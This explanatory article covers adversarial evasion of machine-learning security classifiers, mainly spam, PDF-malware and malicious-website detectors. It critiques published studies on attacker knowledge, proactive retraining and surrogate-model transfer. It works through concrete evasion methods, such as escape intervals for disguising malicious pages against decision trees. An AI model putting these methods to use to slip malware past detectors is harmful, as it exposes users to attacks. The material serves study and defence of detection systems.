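# Adversarial robustness when attackers can access the defender's training data

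## What an attacker can know about a classifier

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning system's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. It matters most for systems that protect people from something harmful, such as spam filters, virus scanners, malicious-website detectors, and the screens that AI companies put in front of their language models. People whom these systems block change what they send and try again.

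An attacker's success depends a good deal on what they know about the classifier. Some attackers can collect the defender's training data and use it to build a close copy of the classifier on their own machines. Others never see the data and can learn about the classifier only by submitting inputs and watching which ones get through. Defenders in both situations often retrain their classifiers on attacks, including ones nobody has tried yet, but it is far from obvious that this works equally well in both.

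### A filter for web pages

Suppose a browser company wants to warn users before they open a page that installs malware. Its engineers label several thousand pages "harmful" or "harmless" and turn each page into a short list of numbers, called features, such as how many scrambled scripts, invisible frames and links to well-known sites it contains. A learning algorithm then searches for a rule, called the classifier, that predicts the labels from the features with few mistakes. The labelled pages are the training data, and the source they come from (the web of that month, as the engineers sampled it) is the training distribution. Two people who draw from the same distribution get similar but not necessarily identical examples.

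Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. An invented filter might use

g(x) = 2 × (scrambled scripts) + 3 × (invisible frames) − 0.5 × (links to well-known sites) − 4

and block any page x whose score is zero or more. The decision boundary is the surface on which the verdict flips from "harmless" to "harmful". Here it is a flat plane in a space of three features. In a neural network it is usually a curved surface in a space of many more dimensions.

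The filter makes a false positive when it blocks a harmless page and a false negative when it lets a harmful page through. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) connects these errors with two different security goals. False negatives let attackers reach what the system protects, while false positives interfere with its normal use. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful pages that get through, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless pages that the filter blocks. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other, so a false-negative rate means little without the false-positive rate. For example, a filter that blocks every page has a false-negative rate of zero but a false-positive rate of 100%.

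### The attacker's problem

Now take a page that really does install malware. It has two scrambled scripts, one invisible frame and two links to well-known sites, so it scores 4 + 3 − 1 − 4 = 2 and the filter blocks it. Its owner wants to carry out an evasion attack: to change the page so that the trained filter gives it the wrong label, while the page keeps its harmful function. Write f(x) for the filter's verdict on a page and c(x, x′) for what it costs to turn page x into page x′. The problem is then to

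minimise c(x, x′) over all pages x′, subject to f(x′) = "harmless" and x′ still doing its harm.

In this example, adding a link takes 1 unit of effort and rewriting a scrambled script in plain code takes 3. The malware needs the invisible frame and one of the two scripts, so the owner can't change those. Adding five links lowers the score to −0.5 and takes 5 units. Rewriting the spare script lowers it to exactly 0, which the filter still blocks, but adding one link as well lowers it to −0.5 for a total of 4 units. No change that takes less effort works. To find this out, the owner would have to know the weights in the formula, or something close to them.

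The condition about harm separates this problem from much of the research on images. In that research, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), the attacker may usually make only a small change, keeping the distance between x and x′ below a fixed ε, on the assumption that a small change preserves the true label. The paper notes that the size of the change may not matter for malware, as long as the altered program still behaves as malware. The condition can also be quite restrictive, since many edits that would lower the score would also break the attack, and others can leave it working but less useful. Barreno and colleagues give the example of spam so heavily disguised that it no longer sells anything.

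*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) considers an attacker who pushes the score g as low as possible within a fixed budget, rather than one who minimizes the cost of evasion. The budget is a maximum distance d_max from the original. The paper uses this version because a defender could slightly adjust the threshold and catch an input that only just crosses the boundary. With a budget of 10, the owner of the malicious page would rewrite the spare script and add seven links, for a score of −3.5. A defender can use the minimum cost to measure how much work evasion takes, and the budget version to measure how often it succeeds for a given amount of work.

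In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data so that training produces a faulty classifier, whereas an evasion attack leaves the trained classifier unchanged.

### Four kinds of access

To solve either version of the problem, the attacker must be able to work out f or g, at least roughly. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists eleven kinds of access an attacker might have to a machine-learning system. For evasion, four distinctions from that list are enough.

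| What the attacker has | What it allows offline | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The exact training set | Training a near copy of the classifier, if the attacker also knows the features and the learning algorithm | A download if the data are public, otherwise a break-in or an insider; then the computing time for training |
| Other data from the same distribution | Training a surrogate model, a stand-in whose boundary lies somewhere near the real one | Collecting and labelling examples; some attacks that fool the stand-in will fail on the real classifier |
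| Query access (submitting inputs and seeing the verdicts) | Nothing by itself, though recorded verdicts can serve as labels for training a surrogate | One submission per answer, and the risk of standing out |
| The model itself | Computing the score of any input, and so checking an attack before using it | Theft, or taking apart software that contains the model |

Bitton and colleagues distinguish classifiers that answer queries with a score from those that return only the decision. The difference is large in practice, because an attacker can use the score to see whether the last change helped even if it did not change the decision. Barreno and colleagues note that an attacker who sends a great many trial inputs may look anomalous for that reason alone.

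Some of these kinds of access make others redundant. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, defines an ordering in which one piece of information dominates another if an attacker can efficiently compute the second from the first. An attacker who has the model can run it, so doesn't need to query it, and one who sees scores can work out the decisions from them. Having the training set does not by itself make access to the model redundant. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) observes that an attacker who completely knows the algorithm, the features and the data can construct the learned classifier exactly. An attacker who lacks any of the three can only approximate it. If the algorithm starts from random numbers, an exact copy requires knowing those too.

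An attacker may need only an approximation of the classifier. Attacks often transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one model also fools another, especially when small changes to an input move the two models' scores in similar directions. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude from published results that knowing about the attacked model helps an attacker most, but that knowing about the training data or training process can largely make up for not knowing the model. Their evidence comes entirely from images, and their conclusion may not hold for malware, which has to keep working after it is changed.

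### Perfect and limited knowledge

Biggio and colleagues (2013) sort attackers by what they know. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows the features, the type of classifier and the trained model. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the features and the type of classifier, but not the trained model or its training data. This attacker collects other data from the same distribution, trains a surrogate on them and attacks the surrogate. If the attacker can query the real classifier, they can label the collected data with its outputs instead of the true labels, so that the surrogate learns to imitate the classifier, including its mistakes.

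Neither description quite covers someone who holds the exact training set but not the model. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a later survey, has a notation with room for that case: it writes an attacker's knowledge as a list of four items, the data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters, any of which the attacker may know or have to estimate. It also adds a "zero-knowledge" attacker, who has no substantial knowledge of the first three but can query the system. (Carlini and colleagues use the same phrase for an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and see no justification for studying such a person.)

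Biggio and colleagues compared their two attackers on PDF files, a common carrier of malware. They took 500 malicious files from the public Contagio collection and 500 harmless ones from the web, and described each file by how often about a hundred keywords occur in its internal structure. They trained the target classifiers on half of the files. These classifiers were neural networks and support vector machines (an older type of classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the examples on both sides). The limited-knowledge attacker had 100 other files, a fifth as many as the defender trained on. The attackers could add up to 50 keywords to a file but could not remove any, because removing objects from a PDF tends to corrupt it.

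With perfect knowledge, the attack got past the simplest target, a linear support vector machine, almost every time after five to ten additions, at a threshold that blocked 0.5% of harmless files. The attacker with 100 files did only slightly worse. The surrogates were trained on the target's own verdicts, but Biggio and colleagues got similar results with the true labels because the target labelled nearly all of those files correctly. In this experiment, query access therefore gave almost no extra advantage to an attacker who already had similar data. However, the set-up favoured the attacker because both sides drew their files at random from the same thousand, which made the two datasets about as similar as possible.

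The neural networks held out better against the plain version of the attack. Far from the boundary their scores hardly change, so an attacker who moves in whatever direction lowers the score gets no guidance. A surrogate has a further weakness, in that its scores are unreliable in regions where it had no training examples. To deal with both, Biggio and colleagues added a second term to the attacker's objective:

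minimise ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h), with x at most d_max from the original.

Here ĝ is the score of the surrogate, or of the real model if the attacker has it. The sum runs over n known harmless examples xᵢ, the function k is larger the closer x lies to xᵢ, h sets the distance within which an example counts as close, and λ is the weight of the whole term. The term steers the attack towards regions where harmless files are common. This made the neural networks much easier to evade for both attackers, but it hindered attacks on the linear classifier because the detour used up some of the additions the attacker could make.

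*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware, calls perfect knowledge a worst case that is unlikely in practice but worth testing, because it puts an upper bound on the damage that less informed attackers can do.

### Why attackers often have the data

Malicious-website detection is the clearest example of shared data. Several organisations publish blacklists of addresses known to serve malware or imitate banks, and anyone can download the listed pages while they are still online. Lists of popular sites provide the harmless examples. Malware researchers share samples in public collections such as Contagio and publish benchmark datasets for comparing detectors. If a company trains on a public benchmark, an attacker can obtain its training data even if the company protects the finished model.

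Attackers may also know some of the training data because they write the harmful examples. A spammer knows what this month's spam looks like and can mail it to a particular filter. If the filter's owner retrains it on incoming mail, the new training set will include some of the spammer's own messages. Huang and colleagues mention that an attacker may be able to eavesdrop on network traffic while a detector of network attacks is gathering its training data.

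Harmless examples are harder for an attacker to get when they are private, as a company's ordinary mail is. Huang and colleagues think it is more reasonable to assume secrecy for data than for algorithms or features, because many organisations already protect user data for other reasons. That protection helps the defender, since the attack on neural networks gained so much from knowing what harmless files look like. But it is seldom complete. Barreno and colleagues point out that training data have to be representative of the real world, which the attacker can also observe.

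### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains the whole system. Only the key, a short piece of information that the users can change at will, needs to be secret. Cryptographers still follow this rule, and Huang et al. and Carlini et al. apply it to machine learning by saying that a defender should assume the attacker knows the defender's method.

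The analogy leaves open what the key would be. Carlini and colleagues give two tests for a legitimate secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract any information about it by querying the system.

Training data make a poor secret. A fresh sample from the same distribution will usually produce a boundary close to the old one, so an attacker who stole the first dataset still has a good surrogate. The PDF experiment in effect demonstrates this, with a replacement dataset only a fifth of the size. Every decision the classifier returns also reveals a little about the boundary. Trained parameters have the same problems. Retraining from a new random starting point changes the parameters, but Huang and colleagues warn that many starting points may lead to the same decisions. Secret features also offer less protection than they appear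 to, since an attacker may be able to approximate them with simpler ones.

Randomness at the time of use comes closer to a secret key. If the classifier draws fresh random numbers for each input, the attacker can know how it draws them without knowing the numbers themselves. Carlini and colleagues explain that adding the same random vector to every output would fail, because the attacker could find the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. *Bridging Machine Learning and Cryptography in Defence Against Adversarial Attacks* proposes a classifier with a secret block. It assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and has the training data but can't access the block, so it does not address an attacker who has all three.

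A defender without a key has to make the classifier itself harder to evade, and the obvious way is to retrain it. The defender can retrain reactively, on attacks already observed, or proactively, on attacks the defender generates before anyone has used them. Kerckhoffs's principle applies here too, so the attacker may know that the defender has retrained, and on what sort of attack, and may change method in response. Carlini and colleagues call such an attacker adaptive, and consider tests against any other kind to be of very limited use. Biggio and colleagues had already suggested adding generated attacks to the training set, which they expected to make the classifier more secure but also raise its false-positive rate.

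## Malicious websites: shared data and proactive training

*An Evasion and Counter-Evasion Study in Malicious Websites Detection* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2014) considers defenders who train website filters on public blacklists. Because the attacker "essentially has access to the same data" as the defender, the attacker can use a near copy of the classifier to disguise malicious pages. The paper proposes a form of proactive training in which the defender disguises pages itself, trains several further classifiers on them, and lets all the classifiers vote.

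In Xu and colleagues' experiments, proactive training worked well when the defender had trained on the same method of disguise that the attacker then used. When the two methods differed, more than half of the malicious pages usually went undetected. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that proactive training is an effective defence.

### The detector and its data

The most reliable way to check a suspicious page is to open it in a disposable virtual machine and watch for an attack. Systems that do this, called client honeypots, are slow. *Detecting and Characterizing Malicious Websites* (Xu, 2014), a doctoral dissertation with a longer version of the same study, reports that a honeypot called Capture-HPC took 199 minutes to check 3,062 addresses, while a classifier that only downloads and inspects the pages took about 4 minutes. Running the classifier first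 and sending only suspicious pages to the honeypot saves time, but malicious pages misclassified as harmless never reach the honeypot.

The classifier in the study takes 124 numbers as input for each page. Of these, 105 are application-layer features, which describe the address, the page and its registration, such as the length of the address, the number of scripts and redirects, and the registrant's country. The other 19 are network-layer features, which describe the traffic between the site and the program that fetches it, such as the download time and the number of different servers involved.

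A learning algorithm called J48 builds a decision tree from these numbers. It finds the single test, such as "is the address longer than 60 characters?", that best separates malicious from harmless training pages, splits the pages by that test, and repeats the search within each group. A new page is classified by applying the tests from the top of the tree down to a leaf, which labels it malicious or harmless. Each leaf therefore corresponds to a box in the space of features, with an interval of values for each feature tested on the way down, and the decision boundary consists of the walls between malicious and harmless boxes.

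The data cover 40 days. Each day the group downloaded five public blacklists, which held 6,763 addresses on average, and used Capture-HPC to confirm which were live and malicious, on average 838. The group found 17,091 distinct malicious sites in total, so each turned up on about two days on average. The harmless examples came from Alexa's public list of the 10,000 most popular sites, of which 9,501 were reachable on an average day. The group trained and tested on about four harmless pages for every malicious one.

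Xu gives the daily sizes of the three sets involved:

| Set | Malicious pages (daily mean) | Harmless pages (daily mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data for the first classifier | 571 | 2,237 |
| Pages for the defender's proactive training | 575 | 2,238 |
| Test pages, which the attacker disguises | 282 | 1,127 |

Together these sets hold 1,428 malicious pages a day, far more than the 838 that the honeypot confirmed, so they probably overlap. Their sizes suggest that the two training sets share most of their pages, which would be harmless. But if the proactive training set overlaps with the test pages, the defender trained on some of the pages that the attacker later disguised, which makes the defence look better than it is.

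On unmodified pages, the first classifier had a false-positive rate of 0.14% and a false-negative rate of 0.79%, which means it missed about two of the 282 malicious pages each day.

### Moving a page out of its box

To show how an attacker uses the tree, Xu and colleagues draw a small one with invented features and values. It has two harmless leaves, which can go by the names A and B:

- leaf A: 7 < X9 ≤ 13, X4 ≤ 0, X16 ≤ 9.1, X18 > 2.3
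- leaf B: X9 > 13, X10 ≤ 3.9, X1 ≤ 1.7

Take a malicious page with X4 = −1, X9 = 5, X16 = 5 and X18 = 5. The tree first tests whether X9 is at most 13 (it is), then whether X4 is at most 0 (it is), then whether X9 is at most 7. It is again, and the page lands in a malicious leaf. The attacker wants to flip that last test without disturbing the ones above it, so X9 has to leave the range up to 7 but stay within the range up to 13:

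([min, max] \ [min, 7]) ∩ [min, 13] = (7, 13]

Here min and max are the smallest and largest values X9 can take. The result is the escape interval, the set of values that take the page out of its malicious leaf. The attacker picks a value from this interval at random, say 8. The page now goes down the other branch, passes the tests on X16 and X18, and reaches leaf A.

The manipulation algorithm F1 works from the bottom of the decision tree upwards. It finds the last test before the malicious leaf, draws a new value for that feature and follows the page down the other branch. If the page lands in another malicious leaf, F1 repeats the step there. F2 starts from the harmless leaves. For each one, it counts how many of the page's features fall outside the ranges that lead to that leaf. It tries the leaf with the fewest mismatches first and moves on to the next if the changes turn out to be impossible.

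F1 and F2 make different changes to a second page, with X4 = 0.3, X9 = 5.3, X16 = 7.9, X18 = 2.1, X10 = 3 and X1 = 2.3. The page has three mismatches with leaf A (X4, X9 and X18) and two with leaf B (X9 and X1), so F2 picks B and sets X9 to 17 and X1 to 1.4. F1 would start from the last failed test, on X4, then also have to fix X9 and X18, reaching leaf A after three changes.

Both algorithms respect constraints. Each new value must be possible for that feature and leave the attack working, and some features, such as the country in which the site is registered, can't be changed at all. Xu adds a constraint for features that move together, because a defender could otherwise catch the disguise just by looking for odd combinations. Longer pages take longer to download, for example, and more redirects mean more look-ups of server names. When the attacker has already changed features X₁ to Xⱼ,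 a linear regression on the training data predicts the next correlated feature as

x̂ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βⱼxⱼ

and the attacker must choose a value within a confidence interval around x̂.

Xu and colleagues omit this last constraint from their paper for lack of space and say a full version will include it. The dissertation applies the constraint in its experiments and reports the same results as the paper to two decimal places, so the paper's experiments probably used it too.

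### What happens to an undefended classifier

Against the first classifier alone, F1 raised the false-negative rate from 0.79% to 87.6% and F2 raised it to 89.1%. F1 changed 7.23 of the 124 features on average and F2 changed 6.19. Disguising a page took less than two milliseconds with F1 and about eight with F2, by Xu's timings.

The pages that the classifier still caught were almost exactly the ones that the algorithms had failed to disguise. F1 found no permissible set of changes for 12.6% of pages and F2 for 11.0%, and in both cases the failure and false-negative rates add up to 100%, within rounding. This is to be expected when an attacker has the model and can check every disguise before using it. The only remaining protection is that some pages can't reach a leaf labeled harmless without breaking a constraint.

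Xu tested two ways of protecting the classifier by making it rely on features that attackers can't change. In the first, the attacker could not change the nine features that a standard selection method ranks as most useful for telling malicious pages from harmless ones. The false-negative rates stayed at 87.4% and 89.1%. In the second, Xu froze the features that F1 had changed most often, including page length and the number of embedded addresses. The rate fell to 59.4% for F1 but only to 78.7% for F2, which changed other features instead. So the features that matter for accuracy are mostly not the ones an attacker needs, and freezing the features that one attacker changes most often still leaves another attacker many to change.

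### Training on one's own attacks

In proactive training the defender runs F1 or F2 on known malicious pages, trains a new tree on the disguised pages together with untouched harmless ones, and repeats. Xu and colleagues describe three strategies for the repetition:

- *Parallel:* every round disguises the original pages against the original classifier. The rounds differ only because the new values are random draws.
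- *Sequential:* every round disguises the pages from the round before, against a classifier trained on those pages.
- *Full:* for each page, every round picks one of its earlier versions at random and disguises it against the latest classifier.

The attacker can follow the same strategies, and it then uses the pages from the last round. In the main experiments, the defender runs eight rounds and the attacker runs one or nine.

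After eight rounds the defender has nine trees, the original and eight new ones. The detector blocks a page if the original tree classifies it as malicious, or if at least five of the eight new trees do, which is a majority of all nine. The original tree's classification is enough to block a page because the defender does not know whether a given page is disguised, and the original is very good at catching malicious pages that aren't.

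The table gives the resulting false-negative rates as percentages. The number before the slash is for one round of attack and the number after it is for nine.

| Strategy on both sides | Trained on F1, attacked with F1 | Trained on F2, attacked with F2 | Trained on F1, attacked with F2 | Trained on F2, attacked with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 7.97 / 8.00 | 9.75 / 7.23 | 74.50 / 67.82 | 80.68 / 60.23 |
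| Sequential | 22.52 / 30.67 | 21.30 / 37.70 | 79.22 / 69.97 | 70.97 / 59.07 |
| Full | 3.68 / 7.97 | 4.40 / 9.91 | 59.68 / 70.01 | 48.16 / 27.01 |

When the attacker and defender both used F1, with full adaptation and one round of attack, the detector missed 3.68% of malicious pages, or about 10 of the 282 in an average day's test. When the attacker switched to F2, the same kind of detector missed 59.68%, or about 168. That is fewer than the roughly 251 that F2 would get past an undefended classifier, but still too many for a working filter.

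The overall accuracy in the mismatched case was 85.68%, but this figure can hide poor detection of malicious pages. Most of the test pages are harmless, so a detector can miss the majority of malicious pages and still classify most pages correctly.

Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to the features that the two algorithms change. F1 targets tests near the leaves, and most often alters the length of the address, the length of the page, the number of embedded addresses, the download time and the number of packets sent. F2 most often alters the number of special characters in the address, the length of the page and the download time. A tree trained only on examples manipulated by F1 learns to recognize the changes that F1 makes.

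Some of those traces may come from how the algorithms pick values. Both draw at random from the escape interval, which can be wide. If the interval for address length runs from 60 to 2,000 characters, for example, the algorithms will often pick a length that hardly any real site has. A tree trained on such pages can learn to spot implausible values without learning much about malicious pages. A more careful attacker would choose values that are common among popular sites, much as Biggio and colleagues used values common among harmless files in their PDF attack.

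### Which result matters to a defender

Xu and colleagues draw their positive conclusion mainly from matched runs. They also recommend that the defender always use full adaptation, and the matched results support this recommendation. Against nine rounds of attack, a defender with full adaptation missed between 7.97% and 9.99% of pages, whichever of the three strategies the attacker used, while a sequential defender missed between 30.67% and 46.68%. Xu and colleagues think that each sequential round preserves less information about the original pages, so the later trees learn from examples that are less and less like the pages they will have to classify.

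They suggest that full adaptation may be a kind of equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing strategy, but they leave the proof open. In the F2 runs, the attacker appears to gain nothing by switching. In the F1 runs, the attacker would have done slightly better by switching (about 10% of pages would have got through instead of 8%). The game also leaves out the choice between F1 and F2, which matters far more than the choice between parallel, sequential and full adaptation.

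If that choice is part of the game, the defender wants to match the attacker and the attacker wants to avoid a match, so neither has a safe fixed choice. The four one-round results for full adaptation are enough to work out the best the defender can do by choosing at random. Let p be the probability of training on F1. The expected false-negative rate is then

- 3.68p + 48.16(1 − p) if the attacker uses F1
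- 59.68p + 4.40(1 − p) if the attacker uses F2

The two are equal, at about 29%, when p ≈ 0.44. This calculation is not in the paper, and it assumes that the attacker can't find out which algorithm the defender trained on. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the defender should assume that the attacker can. An attacker who knows that the defender trained on F1 will use F2, so the defender should plan for 59.68%. That figure is not a worst case, because F1 and F2 are only two simple algorithms among many possible ones. Xu and colleagues list as an open question whether there is a best manipulation algorithm and, if so, what it is.

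Training on both F1 and F2 is the obvious improvement, but the study doesn't test it, and the voting rule complicates it. Suppose the defender trains four trees on F1 and four on F2. An F2 attack that fools the original tree and the four F1 trees would get at most four votes against it, and blocking takes five. The defender would have to lower the threshold, which would produce more false positives, or train every tree on a mixture of disguises. Either might work well against F1 and F2, but a third algorithm would pose the same problem.

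### The cost in false alarms

Xu and colleagues say that a defender can always use proactive detection "without worrying about side-effects". They base this on the runs without an attack, where adding the eight new trees lowered the false-negative rate from 0.79% to between 0.23% and 0.56% but raised the false-positive rate from 0.14% to between 0.20% and 0.93%. On 9,501 harmless sites a day, false alarms would rise from about 13 to between 19 and 88. Even 88 false alarms matter little if a filter only passes suspicious pages to a honeypot for further checks, but a browser that blocks pages outright would stop users from opening 88 popular sites.

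The rates under attack are much worse. In the matched run that missed 3.68% of malicious pages, the detector blocked 2.89% of harmless ones, which would be about 275 a day. Across all the attack runs in the table above, the false-positive rate ranges from 2.10% to 14.06%.

The change in the false-positive rate is hard to explain, because the attacker only changes malicious pages and the defender's trees don't depend on what the attacker does. The same detector should give the same verdicts on the same harmless pages with or without an attack. Either the harmless pages or the detectors must have differed between the runs, but the published description mentions no such difference.

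A related inconsistency suggests that the detectors may have differed from run to run. The attacker's algorithm can't affect the results when there is no attack, yet the no-attack false-positive rate of a detector with full adaptation and F1 is 0.20% in the row for an F1 attacker and 0.72% in the row for an F2 attacker. If the detectors did differ, the low false-positive rates without an attack may belong to different detectors from the ones that stopped the attacks. It would then be unsafe to combine the 3.68% with the 0.20% and conclude that the protection comes with very few false positives.

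A patent application by the same group, *Method and system for resilient and adaptive detection of malicious websites* (2015), reports an earlier run of the experiment on 1,467 malicious and 10,000 harmless addresses, with the expected results. With both feature sets merged into one tree, as in the later paper, the proactive detector missed between 0.7% and 1.3% of disguised pages, and its false-positive rate was 0.0% with and without an attack. The attacker and the defender always used the same manipulation algorithm in that run, so it doesn't show what happens when their algorithms differ.

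### How far to trust the other numbers

Some entries in the 2014 results contain obvious errors. In the sequential run with F1 on both sides and nine rounds of attack, the detection rate of 59.33% and the false-negative rate of 30.67% add up to 90% instead of 100%. The detection rate is probably the misprint, because the reported accuracy of 92.04% fits a detection rate of 69.33%. Accuracy is an average of the rates for malicious and harmless pages, weighted by the number of each, and several other rows imply that about 82% of the test pages were harmless. In another row the two rates add up to 100.10%, a negligible error. Both errors also appear in the dissertation.

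Random variation between runs is a more serious problem, and the study's design allows a rough estimate of it. Xu and colleagues point out that the attacker's three strategies are identical when there is only one round of attack, but they report a separate result for each. For a defender with full adaptation and F1 on both sides, the three false-negative rates are 5.02%, 5.01% and 3.68%. These all measure the same thing, so "about 4 or 5%" would be a fairer summary than 3.68%, the lowest of the three.

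The parallel strategy allows a similar check, because each of its rounds starts from the original pages, so nine rounds should be no better for the attacker than one. The two results are close in the matched runs, but with a defender trained on F2 and an attacker using F1 they are 80.68% and 60.23%. That 20-point gap is large for averages over 40 days, so the exact mismatched figures deserve little confidence, as does any argument about whether more rounds help a mismatched attacker. The main finding still holds, because every mismatched result with full adaptation is at least 27% and every matched one is below 10%.

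### Attacks that the study leaves out

None of the attacks targets the final detector. Xu and colleagues call their attacker adaptive because it runs several rounds, but in each round it tries to evade only a single tree, either the original or one it has trained itself. An adaptive attacker in Carlini and colleagues' stricter sense would try to evade the vote of nine.

With shared data, such an attacker could run proactive training in full and build a similar set of nine trees. To get through, a page must land in a harmless leaf of the original tree and of at least four others. Each leaf is a box, so the attacker can look for a point where five boxes overlap. If the original tree requires X9 to be between 7 and 13 and another requires it to be above 10, any value between 10 and 13 satisfies both. More crudely, the attacker could pick a popular site that the copied detector lets through and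 match its values on every feature they can change. How often either method would work depends on the constraints and would take an experiment to determine.

The defender has something like a secret in the random draws that generate the disguises for proactive training, because an attacker who repeats the procedure gets somewhat different trees. This randomness would protect the detector only if the trees disagreed about many disguised pages. Huang and colleagues raised the same doubt about classifiers trained from random starting points. This study has no data on how often the trees would disagree.

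The group's earlier patent application shows that an attack on only part of a detector can make the detector look more robust than it is. One of the designs it compares uses two separate trees, one for application-layer features and one for network-layer features, and blocks a page if either tree calls it malicious. Without any proactive training, this detector still caught 92.4% of disguised pages. The 7.6% it missed equals the share of malicious pages that the application-layer tree missed before any attack, so the attack seems to have fooled the network-layer tree completely and left the other one unaffected.

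The algorithms in these experiments edit rows of numbers, on the assumption that someone could build a website to match. No one built such a site. The assumption is easy to believe for the number of embedded addresses, but less so for download time, which also depends on the defender's connection. In the patent application, one of the two features that sufficed to evade the application-layer classifier was the postal code in the site's registration record, which Xu later listed among the features that an attacker can't change. The dissertation ends with the admission that other kinds of attack may defeat the defence, and that the simulated attacks may not be faithful, since a change to a page can alter its traffic in ways that no simple formula captures. The simulations could overstate or understate what attackers can do. Real attackers face obstacles that the constraints miss, but they can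 also do things that F1 and F2 can't, such as hiding a page's content from the program that fetches it.

The most basic assumption is that an attacker can rebuild the classifier from the shared data. Xu and colleagues argue that this is possible, but in their experiments they give the attacker the defender's first tree, as a worst case. The rates of 87.6% and 89.1% therefore show what an attacker can do with the defender's actual model. Transfer experiments, in which the attacker has to train a copy, can test how much of that success would remain.

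Such a copy would at least have to be recent. Using a separate dataset covering 160 days, Xu trained classifiers on one day's pages and tested them on later days. Accuracy was high on the day of training but often much lower afterwards, in many cases by the next day, because both malicious and harmless sites keep changing. Blacklisted pages also disappear quickly. Only about one in eight listed addresses was still live and malicious when the honeypot opened it. An attacker who wants the same data as a defender who retrains daily must also collect it daily.

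## Copying a classifier from its data: the transfer experiments

An attacker who has only data can't test a disguised input on the real classifier before using it. Some attackers of spam filters can query the filter and train their surrogate classifiers on its outputs. In the experiments below, the attacker mostly has no query access, which is also true of some of the attacks on PDFrate, a detector of malicious PDF files.

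Surrogates are useful to an attacker but much less reliable than the real model. When the attacker and defender drew their examples from the same source, a surrogate trained on about a thousand examples was enough to fool most targets, provided the attacker could make fairly large changes to the inputs. The attacker often lost most of this advantage when the changes had to be small or the two models had different designs.

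### Following the surrogate's gradient

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derive a formula for how much damage an attack on a surrogate does to the target. The formula uses the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the score moves away from the correct label. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each feature increases, so it points in the direction where a small change to the input raises the loss most.

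Let g be the target's gradient at some input and ĝ the surrogate's. If the attacker changes the input by a small vector δ, the target's loss rises by about δ · g. The attacker doesn't know g, so the natural choice is to move along ĝ instead, as far as the budget allows. With a budget of ε, measured as ordinary straight-line distance, that gives δ = εĝ/‖ĝ‖, and

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε (ĝ · g)/‖ĝ‖ = ε ‖g‖ cos θ

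where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who has the target itself gets cos θ = 1 and a rise of ε‖g‖.

Suppose the target's gradient is (3, 4) and the surrogate's is (4, 3). Both have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so the cosine of the angle between them is 24/25 = 0.96. With ε = 0.1, an attacker following the surrogate's gradient changes the two features by 0.08 and 0.06, which raises the target's loss by 3 × 0.08 + 4 × 0.06 = 0.48. An attacker who knew the target's gradient would have raised it by 0.50. But if the surrogate's gradient were (4, −3), at a right angle to the target's, following it would not raise the target's loss.

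Real gradients have hundreds or thousands of entries. Two random directions in a space of 784 features usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a surrogate with a cosine of 0.3 has learned a good deal about the target. It still gives the attacker only 30% of the rise in loss that full knowledge would. The formula is a first-order approximation, so it ignores how the gradient changes along the way. It works for small steps, and for larger ones if the loss is nearly linear.

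Demontis and colleagues identify three things that govern transfer. Two are in the formula: the size of the target's gradient, and how well the surrogate's gradient lines up with it. The third is how much the surrogate's loss varies when the attacker trains it on a different sample from the same distribution. They measure this as the variance of the loss at a given input,

V = E[ℓ̂²] − (E[ℓ̂])²

where ℓ̂ is the surrogate's loss and E is the average over training samples. V matters because a real attack takes many small steps uphill on the surrogate's loss. If that surface is bumpy, the attack may stop on a peak that exists only because of the particular examples in the surrogate's training set.

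Like Biggio and colleagues, they let the attacker use the whole budget. An attacker working with a surrogate has an extra reason to do so, because an input that has only just crossed the surrogate's boundary may not have crossed the target's.

### Handwritten digits and Android apps

Demontis and colleagues trained target classifiers to tell handwritten eights from nines, using 5,900 images of 784 pixels each. The attacker had 5,900 different images from the same collection and the correct labels, but never queried the target. In a second experiment, the attacker had 1,180 of those images, or 20%. The group tried several kinds of classifier, each in a complex and a simple version, and repeated the experiments ten times.

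The simple versions, which usually had stronger regularisation, made better surrogates on average. Regularisation is a penalty during training that keeps a model from fitting its examples too closely. With a budget of 2, equivalent to changing every pixel by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, attacks built on a simple linear support vector machine trained on 1,180 images raised the average error of the twelve targets to 64%. Training it on all 5,900 images raised that error to 69%. By comparison, the targets misclassified 1–3% of unaltered images, and attackers with full knowledge caused error rates between 66% and 100%, depending on the target.

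More training data did not always help the attacker. When the complex linear support vector machine was the surrogate, the average error its attacks caused fell from 41% to 22% as its training set grew from 1,180 images to 5,900. This is probably because the penalty is fixed while the loss is summed over the examples, so a larger training set weakens the regularisation.

Small budgets give the attacker less room for error, and they show how much two models trained on data from the same distribution can differ. The next table gives results for a budget of 1 when the surrogate and the target were trained with the same algorithm and settings but on different images.

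| Linear support vector machine | Average cosine between gradients | Target's error, attacked with full knowledge | Target's error, attacked through the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex version | 0.14 | 96% | 9% |
| Simple version | 0.88 | 19% | 14% |

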